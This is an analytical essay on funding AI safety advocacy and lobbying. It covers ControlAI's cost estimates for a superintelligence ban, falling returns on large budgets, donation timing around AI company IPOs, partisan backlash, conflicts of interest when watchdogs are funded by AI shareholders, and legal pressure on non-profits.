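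These six steps need an average chance of 68% each to reach 10% overall. That looks high for the political steps, given that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in one American survey. If the top-ten step and the international ban each had a 20% chance and the other four each had a 90% chance, the overall chance would be 2.6%, and each percentage point would cost about $19 million, roughly four times as much as at 10%. Those inputs are guesses too, but they show how sensitive the cost is to the chances assumed.

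Studies of lobbying also suggest caution. At $5 million per point, ControlAI would gain 0.6 points for $3 million. In Kang's model of energy lobbying, unopposed supporters gained about 0.05 points for the same sum. ControlAI would have to be about 12 times as effective as those supporters while pursuing a much harder goal.

Miotti and colleagues argue that a campaign against extinction should get better results because it should face less resistance. They say most political money cancels out because two sides want opposite things, whereas almost nobody wants extinction. They also expect companies to lobby hard whether or not ControlAI grows, and doubt that an industry already spending hundreds of millions of dollars could increase its spending a hundredfold.

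But opponents can agree that extinction would be terrible and still deny that superintelligence is likely to cause it, or warn that China will build superintelligence first. They also don't need to match ControlAI's growth, because blocking a policy is generally easier than passing one.

### Could awareness speed up a race?

A different criticism is that ControlAI could make the danger worse by raising awareness of it. One reader argued that early warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become may want it for military use and social control. Another pointed out that political decisions led to the creation of nuclear weapons as well as to limits on them.

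ControlAI replied that the founders of those companies were behaving as entrepreneurs and researchers usually do. Democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk. And a leader who believes superintelligence would escape human control has no reason to expect to gain power by building it.

The reply depends on officials accepting the whole argument. An official who remembers that superintelligence would be powerful, but doubts that it would be uncontrollable, has a reason to fund a crash programme to build it. ControlAI's focus on extinction makes that misunderstanding less likely than it would be with a general campaign about AI's power, but brief advertisements have little room to argue that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A donor should subtract the chance of starting or speeding up such a programme from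 the chance of a ban. ControlAI's 10% figure doesn't include that subtraction.

### Other attempts at a price

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports on a survey that asked a blogger's readers with experience in AI safety to compare uses of money in 2024. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses. The survey used one additional technical safety researcher as its unit to avoid asking what a dollar was worth. Respondents also valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker in those units. Their answers gave a median of $125,000 per researcher, which the blogger rounded to $100,000.

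Respondents valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy at only about $8.1 million. "Five points" meant moving the expected outcome from the 50th to the 55th percentile of a respondent's own range of possible policies.

One reader called the answer implausibly low, because the US government can set binding rules for every leading AI developer and has a budget of about $6 trillion. The blogger mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for only $2 million to $5 million each, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to buy a five-point improvement.

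The reader was talking about what better policy is worth, and the blogger about what it costs. If a five-point improvement is worth $1 billion, donors should be willing to pay far more than $8.1 million for it, but they may be unable to buy it at any price. Value and cost also differed for the survey's own unit. Respondents valued a graduate of a leading training programme for safety researchers at $100,000, but adding one place cost only a fifth to a quarter of that.

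*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of human life to estimate how much spending on reducing AI risk is justified. In most of the scenarios considered, it is at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even without counting future generations. But the result depends on how well the spending works, so it can't show whether a lobbying group has a good use for another $10 million.

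In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to compare projects by an outcome that is easier to check. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, someone outside a project would act on its new work in a way that is publicly documented and takes effort or carries risk. For ControlAI, that means a sitting parliamentarian signing a campaign statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it means a leading developer or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation.

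Anyone can later check a forecast that another legislator will sign a campaign's statement, which is an advantage over guessing the chance of a ban. But more than 125 legislators have already signed ControlAI's British statement, so a high probability of one more signature would be little evidence of what the next $10 million would achieve.

### Proposals to spend billions

A 2026 proposal would spend billions of dollars of the OpenAI Foundation's fortune on films, advertising, coalition building and elections. Its author argues that safety research can't absorb that much, but Hollywood and political campaigns already do. A blockbuster can cost $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion.

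These comparisons show that media companies could absorb the money, but not that spending it would change AI policy. The proposal's main example of a failure is the documentary *The AI Doc*, which opened in 786 American cinemas with an Oscar-winning director and strong reviews, but sold about 64,000 tickets. By its fourth day it was earning $86 per cinema. The author blames distribution, pointing out that *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about social media, reached 100 million households. But few people may have wanted to pay to see a film about AI risk, in which case a larger marketing budget would have attracted more viewers only at a high cost per viewer.

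The proposal and ControlAI also differ on what to tell the public. The proposal calls for uniting people angry about surveillance, pollution, lost jobs and chatbots that harm children. ControlAI considers it a failure when its staff spend time on most of these subjects, because it thinks vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws. A broad campaign has many more potential supporters, so its returns may fall more slowly as spending rises. But supporters who joined over pollution may accept a law that does nothing about superintelligence.

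### Advertising, state offices and trust

Advertising is the easiest activity to expand in small steps, because another $10,000 buys more views. A donor can also stop it within days if it isn't working.

State operations grow in jumps. Suppose an effective office needs a lobbyist, an organiser and a policy specialist, and costs $750,000 a year. With $500,000, a group might brief legislators but have nobody to organise their constituents, and so achieve much less than two-thirds of what a full office would. The last $250,000 therefore has an unusually high return. After that, an extra $100,000 in the same state may do little, and the group needs another $750,000 to open the next office. The six state staff in ControlAI's $50 million budget would fill two such offices.

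Returns also fall as a group expands to more states. It would start where it expects a winnable bill or where large AI companies are based. It could open offices in all 50 states for $37.5 million a year, but the last few offices might influence very few developers.

Trusted relationships with senior officials are much harder to buy. In the 2024 survey, respondents' answers implied that between four and five extraordinary policy people could improve US policy as much as 93 typical ones. If that is roughly right, a group that can't find another extraordinary person would need to hire about 21 typical people to have the same effect, and a senator's adviser won't make time for all of them.

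ControlAI disagrees that its work depends on such people. Its only employee in Canada had no previous policy experience but briefed 89 lawmakers within about six months. The group expects new hires to do at least as well as earlier ones because they inherit tested materials and can point to existing supporters.

That is good evidence that a group can expand introductory briefings with junior staff, but weaker evidence that it can reach the people who would negotiate a ban. ControlAI itself says those people work in the executive branch, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* found about one meeting between ControlAI and a British minister. Over roughly the same period, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters. Another hundred backbench signatures might persuade a minister to listen, but at some point the campaign needs people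 ministers already trust.

Splitting the money among several groups could slow the fall in returns, mainly if the groups reach different officials or voters. If ten groups with $50 million each had independent 10% chances of securing a ban, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%, compared with ControlAI's 30% estimate for spending the same $500 million itself. But the groups' chances are closely linked, because all ten would need the same few governments to agree.

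### Is a dollar worth more now?

If returns fall as budgets grow, donors should try to avoid giving little in some years and far more in later ones. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman applied this reasoning to the money expected from Anthropic's staff, and Transformer reports that the argument started a wider discussion among donors.

In Kaufman's example, a charity will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but next year's by only 1%.

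If every doubling of the charity's budget adds the same amount of good, the second $100,000 is worth nearly nine times as much this year as next. Even if the extra $9 million might not arrive, giving now is better as long as the chance that it arrives is above roughly one in ten.

Events so far have supported Kaufman's premise. Forecasters had expected Anthropic to go public around June 2027, and reports had suggested a value of $300 billion. The company listed in November 2026 at about five times that.

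The argument is much weaker for groups that the new donors won't support. According to Transformer, organisations such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which want AI development to stop or slow sharply, are unlikely to receive much Anthropic money. The same may be true of ControlAI. If a group's budget will be just as small next year, a dollar given then will do about as much good as one given now, so a donor could reasonably hold some money back for such groups.

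Large funders could also even out budgets from year to year themselves. A funder that expects much more money next year should spend more now, which would leave a smaller gap for small donors to fill. Coefficient Giving's expected growth in 2026 fits this pattern. But that growth may not help groups whose lobbying Coefficient can't or won't fund, and the shortage of grantmakers slows its spending elsewhere.

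Some donors expect their investments to grow quickly, and one investor in AI companies reports average returns of about 65% a year. Even a 65% return wouldn't justify waiting a year to give in Kaufman's example, where a dollar given next year is worth almost nine-tenths less to the charity than a dollar given now. Waiting would be justified at that return if other donors were going to give only $1.5 million next year instead of $10 million.

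Tax gave people who own AI shares a reason to wait for the companies to go public before donating. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains that donors get the full tax benefit by giving shares to charity after a company goes public. Anthropic's staff will have that option once they are free to donate their shares. This reason to wait doesn't apply to people who give cash or support a 501(c)(4).

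Some donors have discussed swaps to get around the delay. Someone with cash would support an Anthropic employee's chosen charities now, and the employee would later support that donor's choices. But nobody could enforce the promise, and by the time the shares become available, the two might disagree about which groups are worth funding.

Waiting also lets donors learn more. By summer 2027 they will know how the new Congress treats AI bills and whether ControlAI's American briefings have produced more than meetings. That information is most useful for deciding on a large advertising campaign, which a group can buy at almost any time, and less useful for work with a fixed deadline. The Texas legislature, for example, holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and next meets in January 2027. A group that opens an office there with money given in summer 2027 will normally have to wait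 until 2029 to pass a bill.

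## What can go wrong when very large sums arrive?

When returns fall, the last dollar does less good than the first, but very large gifts can also leave a field worse off by provoking opponents, tying a cause to one party or making watchdogs depend on the people they watch. Some of these problems have already occurred in AI policy. Others are easier to see in the collapse of FTX and the Trump administration's treatment of other non-profits.

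### How spending attracts opposition

In July 2026 Leicht argued that money from the new AI fortunes would reach Washington through too few organisations. Only a few safety groups have experienced political staff, a working super PAC and contacts in Congress. New donors will either give to those groups or hold back.

Opponents can easily target a small cluster of groups with a recognisable outlook by naming it, raising money against it and running advertisements about it. Leicht thinks they don't have to match its spending, because an attempt to gain influence loses much of its force once people are paying attention to who is behind it.

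Leicht's main example is the Bores primary, in which safety groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. If a dollar of attacks had as much effect as a dollar of support, the opposition cancelled 42% of the spending for Bores, and if attacks were twice as effective, it cancelled 84%. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and Bores might have lost anyway, so the race is consistent with Leicht's argument but doesn't prove it.

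Leading the Future launched before Public First existed, so it was not a response to Public First's spending. If safety donors had stayed out, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation for ending the careers of politicians it disliked. Leicht reports that campaign operatives defend the safety donors' spending on these grounds. Leading the Future still has $20 million, which it can use against the next candidate safety groups support.

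Leicht also says, without naming any of them, that congressional leaders are encouraging members to avoid taking a stand on AI, because money from the two networks turns every race it enters into a fight over AI. Many politicians were evidently still willing to act, since members of both parties sponsored the FRONTIER Act that same month and 11 AI bills advanced out of House committees over the summer. But the public record can't show how many others decided to stay silent.

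Some early donors were also unhappy because they felt the two sides had dragged their money into an escalating fight that enriched campaign consultants and made advertising more expensive.

Leicht also worries that the movement has committed itself to the strategy behind the campaign against Trahan, which is to wait and build broad alliances. He fears that AI safety advocates will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Groups with a record and connections also find it easier to attract the next donor, which reinforces the commitment.

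### Many groups or one coalition

Leicht's remedy is more groups, with different donors, allies and policies. A candidate on the right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not if that donor has roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to campaign on AI risk but refuse to work with anyone tied to the AI companies. Leicht would welcome groups across this range, including some that call for a pause in AI development.

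Such groups take time to build. Leicht thinks a new one needs a record in Washington, senior staff whom people there already trust, and tested messages. He therefore wants future donors to announce now which policies and candidates they would support, so that others can start preparing. Existing foundations could look for founders and pay for early polling.

Donors would have to give up some control, because the best political operatives may accept a funder's goals but won't take orders on tactics. Safety groups would also sometimes oppose one another in Congress. Leicht prefers such disagreement to unity, because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best and a united movement could get a law passed that fails in practice.

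He also sets out the case for a single coalition. Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, but no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion. On this view, donors should fund one PAC and one plan that those allies accept, or give the money to malaria charities instead.

A single coalition also has practical advantages. If one safety group endorses a bill and another runs advertisements against it, the sponsor and the opponents can each quote the group that suits them, and an undecided legislator learns only that the experts disagree. Separate groups also each need their own lawyers, pollsters and managers, all of whom are scarce.

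Leicht replies that the coalition's defenders expect too much from extra money in a fiercely contested race. He thinks political money is most useful when it helps a politician find a way to talk about AI that suits their supporters. After that, more spending mostly goes toward winning elections, and $19 million was not enough to win one primary. He argues that it would be better to offer that initial help to politicians in every camp.

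The marriage equality campaign had a shared plan for the states and an independently funded lawsuit, which suggests that donors can support both coordinated and independent work. Coordination is probably most useful close to a vote, when groups have to agree on amendments, while independence is more useful earlier, when nobody knows which party or committee will decide the outcome.

New groups won't make the movement look broader if the same people fund them all. Crozier (2026) put "independent" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* because of who was backing the organisations. A more varied movement needs different donors, or at least different people choosing the grants.

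### Has funding tied AI safety to the Democrats?

In September 2026 several Trump officials attacked effective altruism, a movement many AI safety donors have links to. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The movement is an easy target for Republicans because about 70% of its members lean left.

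Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, described the field's largest donor to Fox News readers as a Democratic megadonor. The article said critics accuse Moskovitz's network of a coordinated campaign to spread fear of AI.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic as one political operation that has spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. The second figure is the same as Transformer's estimate of what the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth in early 2026. So about 86% of the total appears to be money that the founders had not yet given, may legally keep, and could give to any cause.

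The New York Post said the same report showed more than $611 million in gifts to candidates, 99.8% of them Democrats, and to political and AI safety organisations. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the newspaper's account deceptive. The total mixes campaign contributions with gifts to charities, so it can't show how partisan the charities are. But the reporting illustrates how a donor's other political activity can become a problem for every group that donor funds.

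Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, avoided some grants to conservative groups. After the 2024 election Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but denied that it avoided everything even slightly to the right. He wrote that his team regularly recommended conservative groups to other donors and had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions, but had found few promising proposals in years of looking.

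A critic in the same discussion answered that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that other donors turned down most of what it recommended. A founder who planned to work with Republicans therefore had good reason to expect trouble raising money. Muehlhauser disputed the 95% figure, particularly for his own team, and pointed out that Good Ventures funded plenty of work with Republicans, such as Horizon's fellowships.

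Both could be right, since a funder's reputation can discourage the proposals it says it lacks. A conservative policy expert who has heard that the main funder avoids the right is unlikely to quit a job to apply. Good Ventures said in October 2025 that it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. Conservative founders may be slower to hear about this change than they were to hear about the original policy.

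AI safety has a wider range of supporters than funders. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute called AI the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities that unions and a conservative think tank also signed, though these allies don't necessarily share the movement's fear of human extinction. Public First also backed candidates from both parties in November.

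The attacks may not have worked on the public either. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since they began, and that 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Republican legislators face different pressures because they need the president's goodwill. Losing even a few Republicans who would otherwise have supported a bill could defeat it in the Senate.

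In July, Leicht named Emil Michael as a security hawk whom nobody would mistake for an effective altruist. Michael's attack two months later suggests that an official can dislike effective altruism and still want tight control of advanced AI. Groups without ties to the movement may find it easier to work with such officials.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

An auditor who finds a serious danger in an AI model may delay its release and lower the developer's share price. A donor with $10 million of Anthropic shares lost $850,000 on November 20, when the shares fell 8.5%. If that donor also pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to soften a finding, even without being asked. The donor may also sincerely prefer groups whose conclusions the company can easily accept.

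In February 2026, Anthropic recommended in its safety policy that independent bodies review AI developers' safety claims, and required that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, then noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of non-profits that might do these reviews. A rule against owning shares would not necessarily exclude a group funded by shareholders.

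Transformer asked several organisations how they handle such gifts, including METR and Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses gifts from executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it from large developers | No restriction reported |
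| Tarbell Center | Refuses it from frontier developers | Does not currently accept them |

METR says that it is usually much stricter than its written rule and has turned donations down to protect its impartiality. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have no published policy on gifts from the staff of leading developers. (Tarbell publishes Transformer.)

Even Tarbell's rule about employees doesn't cover early investors in Anthropic such as Jaan Tallinn, who led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, who took part in it. When a Tarbell fellow reported for NBC, the network disclosed that the Future of Life Institute partly funds the centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Such disclosure helps the audience judge a story, but it doesn't reveal which stories a reporter chose not to pursue.

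Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In a statement to Transformer, Coefficient described its work with other donors but didn't address Elmore's charge.

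Muehlhauser had earlier answered a more general suspicion that his organisation protects AI companies by publishing examples of its staff and grantees criticising them in public. He had to withdraw some of the examples after a reader pointed out that those critics had never received a grant. He has also written that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly". Neither the examples nor that statement explains the decision on PauseAI US. Coefficient may doubt that protests work, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reason.

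Owning shares doesn't determine everything a donor supports. Tallinn's fund favours speed limits on AI development, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's breach of the website Hugging Face, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is good evidence that Redwood can investigate OpenAI, but a similar investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test.

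The charities can also gain a financial interest in the companies' success. Stan reports that a possible $40 billion a year in new giving depends on two AI companies listing their shares. A group that expects a large gift of Anthropic shares next year will receive less than it expected if the price falls, even if it owns none now.

Donors can reduce these problems by selling the shares before making grants, paying for several years in advance and not supplying most of a watchdog's budget. An auditor that gets $1 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic's staff can survive losing all of those donors, but if it gets $6 million from them, it would have to dismiss much of its own staff.

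Refusing all such money would also have drawbacks. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about AI workers paying to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than most donors. But he doubts that companies will resist competitive pressure without industry-wide rules. A donor who agrees with both points might fund the people trying to write those rules and leave the audits to others.

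The problem is plainer when AI companies make the gifts themselves. Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* describes Anthropic's $150 million programme to give non-profits AI-trained staff, grants and software. Even a charity that does no work on AI policy may hesitate to criticise a company whose tools and people it relies on.

### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving's share of funding from the five largest AI safety funders has probably fallen, from about three-quarters in 2025 to 58% in 2026. But in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. The field would therefore lose far more money if Good Ventures left now than if it had left a year earlier.

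A large donor can also do damage by leaving only some of the areas it funds. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, including research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the unwelcome surprise and called such heavy reliance on one donor a structural risk. An adviser to another fund estimated that groups in the areas Good Ventures avoided then had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high to get a grant. Good Ventures later reopened some of those areas, but that could not help any group that had already closed.

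FTX is the extreme case. Its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, promised large grants to AI safety and related causes before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. One account suggests the fund may have doubled the money available for AI safety, and people left well-paid jobs to start organisations.

After FTX collapsed, funding fell back to its earlier level, but more people were now looking for grants, so each had a worse chance than before FTX arrived. Moskovitz later wrote that the Future Fund had made it feel as though the field was finally gaining more than one large funder, but having two turned out to give the field little protection.

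Groups could make a similar mistake with pledges of Anthropic money. A group with a $3 million budget might receive a pledge of another $3 million a year. If it hires at once and the donor withdraws, it will have twice the staff it can afford. Waiting to hire until the first payment arrives would lose some time, but it seems wiser unless another funder will guarantee the salaries.

Relying on one funder also exposes the field to that funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) asked new donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", and argued that they could also help build a more effective coalition and support areas that Good Ventures could not. Coefficient has estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient has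 an interest in attracting donors to advise, but it is still unusual for a large foundation to admit to blind spots.

More donors won't bring more independent judgement if they all use the same adviser. Coefficient invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to join its funds. An Anthropic engineer who joins makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune, but the same grantmakers still decide which groups get the money. Transformer points out that many of the groups monitoring Anthropic already employ people who see AI much as Anthropic's staff do.

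Coefficient's record on encouraging a variety of funders is disputed. An organiser of two grant programmes for other donors said that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had declined to pay their running costs and had discouraged the work. Another grantmaker questioned whether a programme that relied on Open Philanthropy could have been independent of it. Moskovitz said he wanted more funders and was sorry if his advisers had hindered that. New AI donors could avoid this problem by hiring their own advisers, or by giving part of their money to people whose views differ from Coefficient's.

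### Should rich donors shape public rules?

In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) complain that the holders of concentrated private wealth decide when to act in the public interest while being "accountable to almost no one". They also estimate that taxpayers cover as much as 73 cents of every dollar the very rich give to charity. Their complaint is about philanthropy in general, but it seems stronger when donors pay to change laws that everyone must follow, since voters can't remove a donor as they can a senator.

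The subsidy is much smaller for unlimited lobbying than for research and public education. In the earlier example of a donor with low-cost shares, federal tax relief covered about 58 cents of each dollar given to a charity, but only about 24 cents of each dollar given to a 501(c)(4). A cash gift to a 501(c)(4) gets no relief.

Industry spends more than the safety side on federal lobbying, but in the 2026 congressional elections, groups favouring light regulation spent much less on candidates than the safety side did. Leading the Future's super PACs had planned to spend more than $125 million, according to Birnbaum (2026). Donors often cite industry spending to defend their own. Fear of industry money may have been a good reason to start raising funds in 2025, but it doesn't justify outspending the industry in 2028.

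The reply also leaves out people who can't afford to join either side. If two groups of technology millionaires pay for most of the advocacy, Congress may hear a lot about pre-emption and audits and much less about the subjects that teachers or warehouse workers would raise.

A better defence is that donors can only pay for an argument, which legislators and voters may reject. Manhattan's Democrats rejected Bores despite all the money spent supporting him. But people can judge an argument properly only if they know who is making it. Public First Action keeps most of its donors anonymous, and the complaint about Leading the Future alleges that two of its super PACs passed over 90% of their spending through its Delaware companies. Donors to a 501(c)(4) can legally name themselves, and those who say they act for the public have little excuse for staying anonymous.

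Leicht dislikes wealthy donors having so much influence, and says he would have preferred to campaign for limits on political money. He argues that the new millionaires will spend money on politics regardless, so others should at least try to make the effects less harmful. His argument supports planning for the money, but doesn't show that any particular donor should give it.

Opponents also accuse the safety movement of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to protect established companies from competitors. In the best-known case, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company Anthropic of this in October 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Donor-funded groups face the same accusation when their money comes from Anthropic's staff or investors.

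The accusation has some force against licensing schemes, as critics of Blumenthal's proposal pointed out. It is less convincing against the main state laws those groups have supported, because those laws put most duties on large developers such as Anthropic rather than on small competitors.

### Subpoenas, tax inquiries and frozen accounts

Opponents can also use the law against advocates. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand that included his private messages about the bill. OpenAI answered that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Calvin said Musk was not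 funding Encode.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk, but messages with legislators about a safety bill had little to do with his lawsuit. Even a subpoena that a judge later narrows can mean weeks of work and a large legal bill for a small group.

Congress has also looked into donor-funded AI work. Senator Cruz demanded records from RAND in 2024. Sumability's *Lawmakers Scrutinize NIST Over AI Safety Research Grants and Standards* reports that members of the House Science Committee had already questioned a planned partnership between RAND and NIST, complaining that outside research on AI safety often lacked evidence and peer review. Legislators have good reason to ask who is advising an agency and whether the research is sound, so not all of this scrutiny is retaliation.

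The official inquiries of 2026 have mostly concerned China. On July 21 six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate groups with foreign links that campaign on AI and data centres. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), singles out the network of Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in China, and names no AI safety funder. The same day, the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, a New York activist group, for its communications with Singham. Sundaram (2026) reports in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* that the group's director called the subpoena an attack on free speech. In September two senior House Republicans accused China of using tax-exempt groups to turn Americans against data centres, Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data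 centers race*.

AI safety groups could become targets if such inquiries widen, because some of their donors are foreign. Macroscopic Ventures is Swiss and Jaan Tallinn is Estonian. Climate groups have already been targeted. In February 2026 the Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate 37 organisations because they had taken money from one foreign foundation. Accepting a foreign grant doesn't by itself make a group a foreign agent, but the group may have to pay lawyers to show that it isn't one.

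Tax status is another weak point. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax exemptions of several left-leaning organisations, including the Open Society Foundations. Senators protested in a letter, noting that it is a crime for senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The groups named in the letter don't work mainly on AI, but the prospect of losing an exemption can discourage donors before any official acts. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that his national political work had made him anxious about retribution.

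The government may not need to win a case to cut off a charity's money. After the Justice Department charged the Southern Poverty Law Center with fraud, several sponsors of donor-advised funds stopped their clients from giving to it. *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (Simani, 2026) found that sponsors make such decisions inconsistently and often without explanation. A former lawyer for one sponsor said the sponsors were protecting their own reputations.

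AI groups rely on these accounts too. Horizon has received more than half of its listed grants through them, and some Anthropic staff keep their charitable money in them. A donor can ask a sponsor in advance what would make it block a grant, and a charity can keep enough cash to operate for a few months without those gifts.

Legal threats also complicate Leicht's plan to have many independent groups, since small groups are the least able to pay for lawyers. Donors could set up a shared legal defence fund, which would help even groups that disagree on most other things.
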